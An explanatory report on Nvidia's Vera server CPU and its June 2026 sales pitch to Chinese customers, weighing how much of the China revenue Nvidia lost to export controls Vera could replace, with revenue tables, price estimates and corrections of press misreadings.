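# What Nvidia Stood to Gain from Selling Vera CPUs in China: Revenue and Stock Reaction, June 2026

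## What is Vera, and what did Nvidia tell Chinese customers in June 2026?

Nvidia is the American chip designer whose graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the arithmetic in training and running artificial intelligence. Vera is its central processing unit, or CPU, the general-purpose chip that runs a server's programs. Intel and AMD have long dominated the market for these chips. On 12 June 2026 Reuters, citing sources, reported that Nvidia had told customers in China they could start ordering Vera. Nvidia's GPU sales there had shrunk to almost nothing by then, raising the question of how much of the lost revenue Vera could replace.

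### What a CPU does in an AI data centre

Nvidia explains the difference between CPUs and GPUs in the *Introduction* to its guide for GPU programmers. A CPU runs each thread (a series of operations that run one after another) as fast as possible and handles a few tens of threads at once. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, and gets through far more work in total. A GPU uses more of its transistors for calculations, while a CPU uses more for caches (small stores of fast memory) and for the circuitry that handles a program's branches.

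Language models run well on GPUs because producing each word means multiplying very large tables of numbers, which is easy to split into parallel pieces. The CPU takes in requests, moves data and schedules the work. This is a fairly small part of the job when a chatbot answers a question from information already in the model. The CPU's share grows with AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses other software.

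In an example from an Nvidia technical post about Vera, a model running on the GPU generates a command to compile and run a short program called hello.c. The CPU compiles the program, runs it and returns the output, "Hello, world!", with a success code. The GPU takes this as input, and the model produces its next step. The task cannot continue until the CPU finishes. Searching files, querying a database and running a test suite work the same way, and a long task repeats this loop many times.

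The share of an agent's time spent on the CPU varies widely by task. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) timed agents on seven benchmarks. Tools running on the local machine took 62% of the time when the agent answered questions by searching a local collection of documents, and 39% when it wrote or repaired code. They took 10.5% in web search, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for remote services.

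The CPU's share of an agent's running time also depends on the GPU. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran the same agents on two machines. Running commands and code took 25% to 38% of a coding agent's time on the machine with the weaker GPU, but up to 65% on the one with Nvidia's H200, because the model ran faster. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs, but one would expect a faster GPU to leave the CPU with a larger share of the remaining time.

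In its launch post for Vera, Nvidia cited Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. If the CPU accounts for a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole task becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Nvidia says Vera runs agents' work at up to 1.8 times the speed of rival x86 chips. If all the local tool time shrank by that factor, then with the shares that Choi and colleagues measured, a coding task would run about 1.2 times as fast, a document search about 1.4 times and a web search about 1.05 times.

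Even that may be generous. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, raised the clock speed of an Intel desktop processor from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz and replayed recorded coding tasks on it. Counting only the time outside the GPU, the typical task ran 1.15 times as fast with one agent on the machine and 1.34 times as fast with eight. A desktop chip is a poor proxy for a data-centre chip, and Vera has advantages besides clock speed. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like CPU time does not shrink in proportion to the increase in core speed.

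The case for buying many CPUs rests at least as much on capacity as on speed. An operator running thousands of agents at once needs CPUs to run their code, and so does a laboratory that trains models by scoring their attempts at tasks. By mid-2026, server CPUs were scarce. Intel had told Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months, and AMD was describing the world market as tight.

### The chip and how Nvidia sells it

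Vera has 88 cores, each able to run its own program. Nvidia designed the core, called Olympus, to run two threads, for a total of 176 per chip. Nvidia lists up to 1.5 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, of up to 1.2 terabytes per second. That is about 14 gigabytes per second for each core, which Nvidia says is roughly three times what conventional data-centre CPUs offer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Opens Vera CPU Sales to China as Early as August* (2026).

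Vera's cores use the Arm instruction set, a list of the basic commands a processor can carry out. Intel's and AMD's server chips use a different one, x86. Software built for x86 will not run on Vera until someone rebuilds or translates it, which adds work for companies that switch.

Nvidia designed Vera to work with its Rubin GPUs, and still sells the two together in a system called Vera Rubin. Vera also comes on its own in two main forms. Server makers offer machines with one or two of the CPUs, cooled by air or liquid, that fit into almost any data centre. The larger form is a liquid-cooled rack with 256 CPUs, or 22,528 cores in total. Nvidia advertises that a rack can sustain "more than 22,500" separate environments for agents at full performance, or about one per core.

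When Nvidia launched Vera in March, it claimed up to 1.5 times the speed of rival x86 platforms, comparing the chip with AMD's EPYC Turin and Intel's Xeon 6 Granite Rapids. By the end of May, the claim had risen to 1.8 times. Nvidia has used that figure for the time a task takes, for the performance of each core, and for three particular jobs (compiling code, running Python tools and analysing software). These measurements are not interchangeable, because a chip with faster cores can still be slower overall than a competitor with more cores. Nvidia also cited Phoronix, a publisher of open-source benchmarks, as having found Vera fastest overall on agent-style work. However, Mujtaba noted in *NVIDIA Pivots to CPUs to Salvage China Revenue After GPU Restrictions* that AMD published benchmarks in which its own processors came out well ahead. The 1.8 figure is best read as Nvidia's own claim for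 favourable cases.

### From launch to full production

Nvidia launched Vera as a standalone product on 16 March 2026 at its GTC conference in San Jose. In the press release, Nvidia (2026) said the customers working with it to deploy the chip included the Chinese companies Alibaba, which runs one of the country's largest cloud businesses, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It also said that Vera was in full production and that partners would have it in the second half of the year.

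In May an Nvidia vice president hand-delivered the first complete systems to American customers Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle, according to the company's blog (Nvidia, 2026). On 31 May, at a second GTC event in Taipei, Nvidia (2026) again announced full production and promised systems from server makers and cloud companies "starting this fall".

That second announcement listed ByteDance both among the customers exploring Vera and among the cloud providers planning to deploy it. Alibaba was on neither list. Nvidia gave no reason, and the omission is weak evidence that Alibaba had lost interest. "Collaborating", "exploring" and "planning to deploy" do not mean buying, and Nvidia had not yet said publicly that anyone in China could order Vera.

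### The Reuters report of 12 June

The Reuters exclusive *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients, sources say* reported that Nvidia had told Chinese clients that Vera could be available as soon as August and that they could begin placing orders. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. It did not say whether they worked for Nvidia, its customers or firms in between.

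The sources also said that some Chinese clients had shown interest, though Reuters attributed each further detail to a single source. One said a large cloud company planned to order more than 300 two-CPU servers and test them before deciding on official orders. Another doubted whether early interest would lead to large-scale use, partly because of software compatibility. One source also said clients planned to start with tests in their data centres outside China.

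Nvidia declined to comment, and Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond. The rest of the article was background from other sources, including price estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis and Nvidia's forecast of $20 billion in Vera revenue for the fiscal year.

Three sources in agreement are reasonable grounds for believing that the sales pitch took place. An on-the-record remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provides some further support. Asked in Taipei in May whether the company's CPU forecast included China, he answered "I would think so", which The Next Web's *Nvidia's Vera CPU is its side door back into China* mentioned alongside the Reuters news. The evidence for actual demand was much weaker, consisting of general interest and one person's account of a company's plan to buy a batch for testing. Reuters did not report any signed orders.

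### What later articles added

Within two days, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* that Chinese cloud companies were "already testing more than 300 Vera servers", citing Reuters. But Reuters had described a single company, which had not yet ordered the servers. The difference matters for sales estimates because 300 servers under test would have meant that Nvidia was already delivering.

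Tom's Hardware also inferred that if Chinese buyers could get chips in August, during a worldwide shortage, they were probably near the front of the queue. That is possible, but little in the Reuters report supports it. Reuters did not compare the August date with what Nvidia was telling customers elsewhere, and American companies had received their first systems in May. The one reported Chinese plan was for two-CPU servers, and SemiAnalysis expected their supply to pick up later than that of the big racks.

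By 14 June, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) was reporting both additions as fact. In *抢Intel/AMD饭碗！NVIDIA通知中国客户*, it said that more than 300 Vera servers were in testing at Chinese cloud companies, that at least one leading provider had settled a preliminary purchase plan, and that Nvidia had given Chinese customers high priority in allocating its output. It described the August date as earlier than the autumn schedule given in Taipei. But in March Nvidia had already given a window of the second half of the year, which includes August.

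Other changes were smaller. Mujtaba turned the interest of "some" clients into "a lot of interest". The Next Web pointed out that it was unclear whether Nvidia would need a US government export licence to ship a CPU as advanced as Vera to China. On that question, the Reuters article had said only that CPUs could prove "less fraught" to sell than GPUs.

### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025, and fiscal 2027 most of calendar 2026. Press reports often don't make this distinction clear. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) covers the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which is Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2027.

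Nvidia's fiscal 2027 also has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52, with the extra week in the fourth quarter, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US companies file with the securities regulator. The extra week makes that quarter nearly 8% longer, so its results look slightly better in comparisons with 13-week quarters.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Dates | Weeks | Events for Vera |
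|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 January to 26 April 2026 | 13 | Launch on 16 March |
| Second | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 13 | Reuters report of 12 June |
| Third | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | 13 | August, the earliest date given to Chinese clients |
| Fourth | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 14 | End of the period for the $20 billion forecast |

If the August date held, Chinese orders could add to Nvidia's revenue in at most two quarters of fiscal 2027. The first ended on 25 October, and Nvidia published its results on 17 November.

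## How much revenue had Nvidia lost in China?

Nvidia's annual sales to customers based in China, including Hong Kong, had fallen by a little over $10 billion, from a peak of $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $14.6 billion in the four quarters to April 2026. Those were the latest quarters Nvidia had reported when news of the Vera sales pitch came out. Estimates of what Nvidia could have sold without restrictions put the loss several times higher, but they depend on much less certain assumptions.

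### China revenue by year

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia changed how it assigns sales to countries, so the table has two series. The figures by billing location come from Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and the following year's report. Those by headquarters come from its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and the quarterly filing for the three months to 26 April 2026. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

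| Fiscal period | Total revenue | China, by billing location | Share | China, by headquarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26,914 | 7,111 | 26.4% | – | – |
| 2023 | 26,974 | 5,785 | 21.4% | – | – |
| 2024 | 60,922 | 10,306 | 16.9% | 12,330 | 20.2% |
| 2025 | 130,497 | 17,108 | 13.1% | 25,048 | 19.2% |
| 2026 | 215,938 | – | – | 19,677 | 9.1% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 81,615 | – | – | 4,550 | 5.6% |

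Nvidia's revenue from China grew quickly in fiscal 2024 and 2025, but China's share of total revenue shrank because sales elsewhere grew faster. The share fell steeply in fiscal 2026, more because of growth elsewhere than because sales in China declined. If Chinese customers had bought another $25.0 billion that year, their share would still have fallen to 11.3%.

The annual figure for fiscal 2026 also doesn't show how sharply purchases fell after the first quarter. Chinese customers bought $9.7 billion in that quarter, 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only $10.0 billion in the next three quarters combined, or about $3.3 billion a quarter. Their purchases partly recovered to $4.55 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, still less than half of what they had bought a year earlier.

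### Billing addresses and headquarters

Nvidia used to count each sale under the country where it billed the customer, and many customers paid through a single office in Singapore. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, to Singapore, but noted that shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue.

Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. Singapore no longer has its own line, and Nvidia revised its fiscal 2025 revenue from China from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. Most of the additional $7.9 billion presumably came from Chinese companies that had been paying through offices abroad.

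The old method could lead outsiders to underestimate how much Nvidia had at stake in China. Botros (2025), in *Trump's chip restrictions could slash Nvidia's revenue by 10%, Wedbush analysts say*, reported an estimate by the brokerage Wedbush that China made up slightly over 10% of Nvidia's revenue. That is fairly close to the 13.1% Nvidia had published for fiscal 2025, but only about half of China's share when revenue is counted by customer headquarters.

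Classifying revenue by customers' headquarters gives a better picture of who is buying, but it can still overstate or understate Chinese demand. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds Nvidia GPUs into servers and sells them to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia counts the GPU sale as revenue from Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Revenue from Taiwanese customers totalled $42.3 billion, so end customers in the rest of the world, including China, can account for at most about $10 billion. Chinese end customers probably account for much less.

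Nvidia's China revenue figure can also err in the other direction, because it includes graphics chips that a Chinese manufacturer buys for computers it sells in Europe and servers that a Chinese cloud company buys for a data centre in Malaysia. It excludes GPUs that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers and smuggled chips that they buy. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies but a poor measure of how much Nvidia hardware they use.

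### The claim of $25 billion, or 32% of revenue

On 12 June, the day of the Reuters report, the investor site Stocktwits gave a much higher figure for China's share. Malik (2026), in *NVDA Stock Heads For Fourth Week In Red*, wrote that Nvidia's sales in China had peaked in 2024 at $25 billion, about 32% of its revenue that year. The dollar amount is correct if "2024" means fiscal 2025, which ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025. But the 32% is wrong, because Nvidia's total revenue that year was $130.5 billion, which makes China's share 19.2%.

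No year in the table comes to 32% by either method, and the closest is fiscal 2022 at 26.4%. Someone may have divided by the figure for the United States instead of the total, since $25.0 billion is 32.3% of the $77.5 billion that American customers bought in fiscal 2025. The match is the only evidence for this explanation.

Malik also wrote that, according to Huang, Nvidia's revenue from China had effectively dropped to zero. But the month before, Nvidia had reported $4.55 billion in revenue from China for its latest quarter. Its sales of data-centre GPUs there had fallen to about zero, after almost four years of restrictions.

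### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI GPUs, to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips more slowly to stay within the export limits.

The effect of this first rule is hard to see in the annual figures. Revenue from China fell 19% in fiscal 2023, but the rule applied only to the last five months of that year. Nvidia's gaming revenue also fell 27% worldwide, which would have reduced sales in China even without export controls.

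The US government tightened the limits in October 2023. The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800, several weaker data-centre chips and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The limits also applied to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by having the chips delivered to another country.

This time the effect was quick. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*, reported that China's share of data-centre revenue had shrunk to that level in the quarter to January 2024. But Nvidia had another chip for China, the H20. It did far fewer calculations per second than the H100 but kept fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is generating text.

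Revenue from China then doubled in fiscal 2025. The H20 was probably the main reason, since it brought in nearly half of Nvidia's China revenue in the next quarter. Up to this point, the US limits had lowered the quality of the chips Nvidia could sell in China more than they had reduced its income there.

### The H20 charge

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could not avoid it by making a similar chip with the same bandwidth.

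Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter, all made before the new requirement. According to a summary of the earnings call by the investor site Alpha Spread, Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had committed to buy. When it announced the charge in April, Nvidia had expected it to be $5.5 billion, Botros reported. The news site The Decoder listed the $4.5 billion next to the $2.5 billion in lost sales, but adding them together would be a mistake because the charge is a cost. It lowered Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter by about ten percentage points and had no effect on revenue.

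### Licences without sales

In August 2025 the US government began licensing some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that no regulation required this, and that Nvidia had warned investors that such a demand could lead to litigation. Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast.

H20 sales under these licences came to about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2026. Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion in a single quarter, so these sales made up less than 1% of that amount.

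The Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20, so US licences were no longer the only obstacle. After members of Congress proposed laws that would require certain features in Nvidia's chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as US law required. The regulators had set conditions on Nvidia's treatment of those customers when they approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

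An official Chinese plan also endorsed efficiency standards for AI chips in new and renovated data centres, based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 had a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing power, so a strict standard on the second measure could disadvantage the design that had made the chip exportable. Nvidia's May 2026 filing treated this as a future risk, which suggests that the standards were not yet keeping the company out of China.

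By October 2025 Huang was saying that Nvidia had gone from "95% market share to 0%" in China and that all its forecasts assumed "zero for China", according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. He was referring to AI accelerators. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers products that needed no licence, such as gaming and workstation GPUs.

### The H200 licences

In February 2026 the US government began granting licences to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in China. Nvidia described the permitted quantities as small. Each chip had to be inspected in the United States before it went to China, so it would incur a 25% US import tariff. The tariff gave Washington a share of the proceeds, which it had never formally arranged for the H20. Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass the tariff on to its customers.

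In its filing for the quarter to April, Nvidia reported no revenue from the H200 licences and said it did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. It described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre computing. Around the same time, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had conceded the market to local companies and that Huawei was doing well, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). He had joined President Trump's delegation to China in May, but Malik noted that the visit produced no definite approval for H200 sales.

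When Nvidia began offering Vera, about ten Chinese companies had US licences for the H200 but none had received a delivery, according to the Reuters story carried in ARY News' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026). Chinese officials were withholding approval in order to support domestic chipmakers.

Some H200s did arrive in China over the summer. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Li (2026) also reported, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that deliveries were negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew.

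In August China let ByteDance and the internet company Tencent import H200s under case-by-case import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

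### How large the loss was

Estimates of the loss depend on assumptions about what Nvidia would otherwise have sold. The table gives the results of three approaches, with two versions of the first.

| Way of counting | Loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from the peak year, by fiscal year | $5.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Fall from the peak year, latest four quarters | $10.5 billion | May 2025 to April 2026 |
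| H20 sales that Nvidia said it could not make | $10.5 billion | 9 April to 27 July 2025 |
| Shortfall against Huang's $50 billion | $30 billion to $45 billion | Fiscal 2026 |

Reported sales show how far Nvidia's revenue from China fell from its fiscal 2025 peak. It was $25.0 billion that year and $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, a fall of $5.4 billion. But Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely for about the first ten weeks of fiscal 2026. Replacing that year's first quarter with the first quarter of fiscal 2027 removes those weeks and gives four-quarter revenue of $14.57 billion (19.68 − 9.66 + 4.55), which is $10.5 billion below the peak.

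Both versions assume that sales in China would have stayed at $25.0 billion. This is very cautious, since Nvidia's revenue elsewhere grew to 2.3 times its fiscal 2025 level over the same period. If sales in China had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $57 billion in the four quarters to April 2026, and the loss would be about $42 billion.

**Sales that Nvidia said it could not make** came to $10.5 billion. This was $2.5 billion of H20s that went unshipped in April 2025 plus $8 billion that Nvidia expected to lose in the following quarter. The total matches the fall from the peak by coincidence, as it covers less than four months and only one product. The $2.5 billion is fairly solid because those deliveries were due within weeks. The $8 billion was a forecast by Nvidia, which opposed the licence requirement and had reason to stress the damage.

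At $8 billion a quarter, Nvidia would have lost $32 billion in H20 sales in the four quarters to April 2026. Nvidia did not claim this total, which assumes steady demand for an ageing chip and a Chinese government willing to let companies buy it. By the autumn of 2025, the government was clearly unwilling.

In August 2025 Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity, as Fortune reported. If he meant annual sales of all Nvidia products, the shortfall in fiscal 2026 was about $30 billion. If he meant only data-centre chips, it was about $45 billion, because H20 sales that year were less than $5 billion.

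The $50 billion estimate assumes that both governments would let Nvidia sell competitive chips in China and that it would keep most of the market against Huawei and other local suppliers. Huang was arguing for permission to sell there, so he had an interest in giving a large number. The estimate is twice Nvidia's best year in China, $25.0 billion, but it is close to the annual rate implied by sales in early fiscal 2026. In the first quarter, Nvidia's China revenue apart from the H20 was about $5 billion. Adding the expected $8 billion in H20 sales gives $13 billion a quarter, or $52 billion a year.

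The loss to Nvidia as a whole was probably smaller than any of the higher figures. Its GPUs use manufacturing capacity and memory that were in short supply, so at least some of any additional sales in China would have replaced sales to other customers. Nvidia's total revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2026, although Wedbush's analysts had suspected in April 2025 that it could fall by as much as China's share. However, Nvidia had no comparable market for the H20s already in stock, and the $4.5 billion charge reflects that.

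Nvidia also might not have recovered much of the loss if the US government had lifted its limits. Nvidia argues that export controls shut it out and helped its Chinese competitors grow, which may well explain how the loss began. But once it had US licences, it sold about $60 million of H20s and, by June 2026, no H200s. By then, the Chinese government's refusal to let companies buy the chips was at least as great an obstacle as US law.

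Nvidia had lost its data-centre GPU business in China. Between the first quarters of fiscal 2026 and 2027, its quarterly revenue from China fell by $5.1 billion, $4.6 billion of which came from the end of H20 sales. Its other sales to Chinese customers stayed fairly steady at about $4.5 billion a quarter. Vera would have needed to bring in more than $4 billion a quarter just to replace the H20 sales Nvidia had been making.

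## How much could Vera have earned in China?

Neither Nvidia nor the press reports of June 2026 gave a sales figure for Vera in China. If China made up a plausible share of the company's worldwide Vera forecast, sales there would have been roughly $1 billion to $4 billion for the period to January 2027. The one purchase plan Reuters described was worth about $12 million. Even $4 billion would have been less than half of what Nvidia used to earn from the H20 in two quarters.

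### The billion-dollar claim

Nvidia hopes for a billion-dollar business in China ("hofft auf ein Milliardengeschäft"), according to the summary at the top of *Nvidia startet neue Offensive in China* (2026), which the German investor site wallstreetONLINE published on the morning of 12 June. The portal FinanzNachrichten carried the same text as *Neuer Prozessor* (2026).

A reader would naturally assume that the billions were to come from China, since the previous sentence is about China. But "Milliardengeschäft" can mean one billion or many, and it implies no particular period.

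The claim probably goes back to a line in the Reuters article of the same day. As ARY News carried it, when Huang unveiled Vera in March, he expected it to become Nvidia's "next multibillion-dollar business". He was talking about the product as a whole, three months before anyone reported a sales pitch to Chinese customers, and Reuters gave no revenue figure for China.

The meaning of another of Huang's remarks changed in a similar way. Webull's *Chinese Customers Can Now Order NVIDIA's Vera CPUs* told investors that in May he had included China in a $200 billion CPU opportunity and called the country a "very important" and "very large" market. But the Reuters reporters Lee and Blanchard, who covered his arrival in Taipei on 23 May, quoted those words in a passage about the H200 GPU, where Huang was saying that it would be terrific to serve the Chinese market with that chip.

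He said "I would think so" when asked whether the $200 billion included China. This was the closest he came to a CPU forecast for the country, and it included no share, amount or date.

### What the $20 billion covers

Nvidia gave its own forecast for Vera on its 20 May earnings call, when Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year" (*Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Companies use "visibility" to mean business they expect, usually a mixture of firm orders and customers' stated plans.

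Although described as "total CPU revenue," the $20 billion forecast excludes the Veras that Nvidia sells inside Vera Rubin systems. When Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked about this, Huang replied, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU." Later in the call, he said standalone Vera was not part of the $1 trillion in GPU platform sales that Nvidia foresaw through 2027, so the two forecasts do not overlap.

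Huang's answer is better evidence than Kress's phrase because he was asked directly what the number included. He listed four uses for Vera: alongside Rubin GPUs, on its own, in storage systems, and in systems for security and confidential computing. But he did not make clear whether the $20 billion includes the storage and security systems, which combine the CPU with a network card and Nvidia software.

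At $20,000 each, the minimum price SemiAnalysis gave for a single Vera, Nvidia would have to sell 1 million chips to make $20 billion. Tom's Hardware put the number at 4 million, using a leaked Morgan Stanley estimate of about $5,000 per chip. But $5,000 is what Morgan Stanley thought the largest cloud companies would pay for a Vera inside a rack of Rubin GPUs, and Huang had excluded those chips from the $20 billion.

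The brokerage GF Securities' estimate is also much closer to 1 million. Zafar, in *NVIDIA's Vera CPUs Set to Outrun Intel and AMD x86 Chips*, reported that GF expected Nvidia to ship 1.2 million CPUs in fiscal 2027 and 4.2 million in fiscal 2028. If GF included CPUs shipped with GPUs, the standalone number would be lower and the average price higher. Either way, this was a big step for Nvidia, which had shipped nearly 2.5 million of Vera's predecessor, Grace, in total by June, according to Tom's Hardware.

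In July, Traderzeitung's *Jenseits des Grafikprozessors!* reported that Bank of America saw potential Vera revenue of $20 billion in the second half of 2027. This may well mean fiscal 2027, whose second half runs from late July 2026 to January 2027, in which case the bank was repeating Nvidia's number. If it means calendar 2027, the forecast is new and covers a later period.

### Whether the $20 billion included China

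Nobody at Nvidia said publicly whether the $20 billion included Chinese orders. Huang's "I would think so" was about the $200 billion market.

In its results for the quarter to April, Nvidia said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook". Data-centre compute would presumably include a server CPU such as Vera. But the revenue outlook covered only the quarter to 26 July, and the earliest date Nvidia had given Chinese customers was August, so the outlook did not cover the months in which Vera could have been sold in China.

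Nvidia did not need China to meet its target if it could sell every chip it made elsewhere, and Huang had told analysts that he expected supply to limit the company "throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". The Next Web took the opposite view under the heading "A $20bn bet that needs China", arguing that China is too big a market to write off, which may be true over several years.

### The $200 billion market

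Kress and Huang both said that Vera opened a new $200 billion total addressable market (TAM) for Nvidia, meaning the amount that all customers would spend on this type of product, whoever sells it. Neither gave a year for the figure.

Nvidia's $200 billion figure cannot describe the market in 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that $20 billion was about two-thirds of the x86 server CPU market, which implies a total of about $30 billion. Arm chips add to this, but nowhere near enough to reach $200 billion. In the forecast Zafar reported, GF Securities expected the CPU market to reach $211 billion by 2030. The two figures are close, which suggests that Nvidia was also thinking of roughly the end of the decade.

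On the call, Huang argued that AI agents would drive such growth. He said the world has about a billion human computer users and will eventually have billions of agents. He expects each agent to use browsers, compilers and other tools as a person uses a PC, and most of those tools run on CPUs.

The argument is reasonable about the direction of the market but gives little indication of its size. An agent might need a whole processor or a small fraction of one, and Huang also said that Nvidia was working to move many of these tools onto GPUs. In its version, GF assumes that agents will make up 30% of the computing used to run AI models. If the share is half that, the market will be much smaller.

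### Vera prices

SemiAnalysis told Reuters that a Vera CPU would cost "well north" of $20,000 before bulk discounts, and that a full rack of 256 would cost around $10 million, depending on the memory. At $20,000 each, the CPUs would account for $5.1 million, about half the rack's price. The full rack works out to about $39,000 per CPU.

Memory probably explains much of the difference. According to ServeTheHome, a rack holds up to 400 terabytes of memory, on thin trays with up to eight CPUs each. Memory was expensive in 2026, and IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecast that prices would keep rising through at least the second half of 2027.

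The table shows how much hardware Nvidia would have to sell to reach various amounts. The columns are alternatives.

| Revenue | Full racks at $10 million | Single chips at $20,000 | Two-CPU servers, counting only the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | About 1 | 600 | 300 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| $2.6 billion | 260 | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| $4.6 billion, H20 sales in the last quarter before the ban took full effect | 460 | 230,000 | 115,000 |
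| $20 billion | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

A hundred racks, containing 25,600 CPUs, would bring in $1 billion. Nvidia would need to sell about twice as many CPUs singly to match that. Revenue would therefore depend heavily on whether Chinese customers bought Vera in racks or as single CPUs, though profit would differ less because Nvidia has to pay for the memory.

These prices are uncertain in both directions. "Well north" of $20,000 could mean $25,000 or $30,000, which would reduce the number of chips needed to reach $1 billion. Discounts would increase it, and large cloud companies rarely pay list price. Morgan Stanley's $5,000 figure suggests how low Vera's price can go in a big enough deal, although a customer buying a rack full of GPUs cares about the total price, not how Nvidia divides it up. At that price, Nvidia would have to sell 200,000 chips to bring in $1 billion.

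### The planned order for 300 servers

The Reuters article mentioned one Chinese purchase plan, for more than 300 servers with two Veras each. Three hundred servers would hold 600 chips, worth $12 million at $20,000 each. Using the rack price per CPU gives about $23 million, but that probably overstates Nvidia's share, because other manufacturers build the two-CPU servers and may supply many of the other parts.

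For comparison, Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to April was $81.6 billion, or about $900 million a day, so it took in $12 million roughly every 20 minutes. Nvidia would have needed more than 80 orders of this size to reach $1 billion in chip sales alone.

The order was only for a trial. Tom's Hardware and 快科技 reported the planned tests as already under way, and wallstreetONLINE similarly wrote that the first customers were testing the technology. The mistake matters because tests running in June could have led to a large order over the summer and revenue before the end of the fiscal year.

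The servers would have arrived in August at the earliest, so the tests would probably have lasted into the autumn. The test machines might have come after August, because SemiAnalysis expected two-CPU servers to follow the racks. Any follow-up order would then have had to be placed, built and delivered by 31 January to count towards fiscal 2027.

### The CPU shortage

Nvidia's best argument to Chinese buyers was that its competitors couldn't deliver quickly. In February, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China of shortages. According to the story, which RTÉ carried as *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and quoting delivery times of up to six months. Prices for Intel's server products in China had generally risen by more than 10%. The wait for some AMD products was eight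 to ten weeks.

The shortage had several causes. Intel was having trouble with manufacturing yields, the proportion of chips that come out working. AMD depends on TSMC, which was giving priority to AI chips and had little capacity left for CPUs. A distributor told Reuters that rising memory prices had also made Chinese customers buy CPUs earlier than planned, to lock in cheaper memory for the same servers.

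This last cause is a reason to be careful about extrapolating, because some of what customers buy early to beat a price rise is what they would otherwise have bought later. Intel also said in February that supply would improve from the second quarter onwards. However, in May AMD still called the market "tight" and expected supply constraints to persist.

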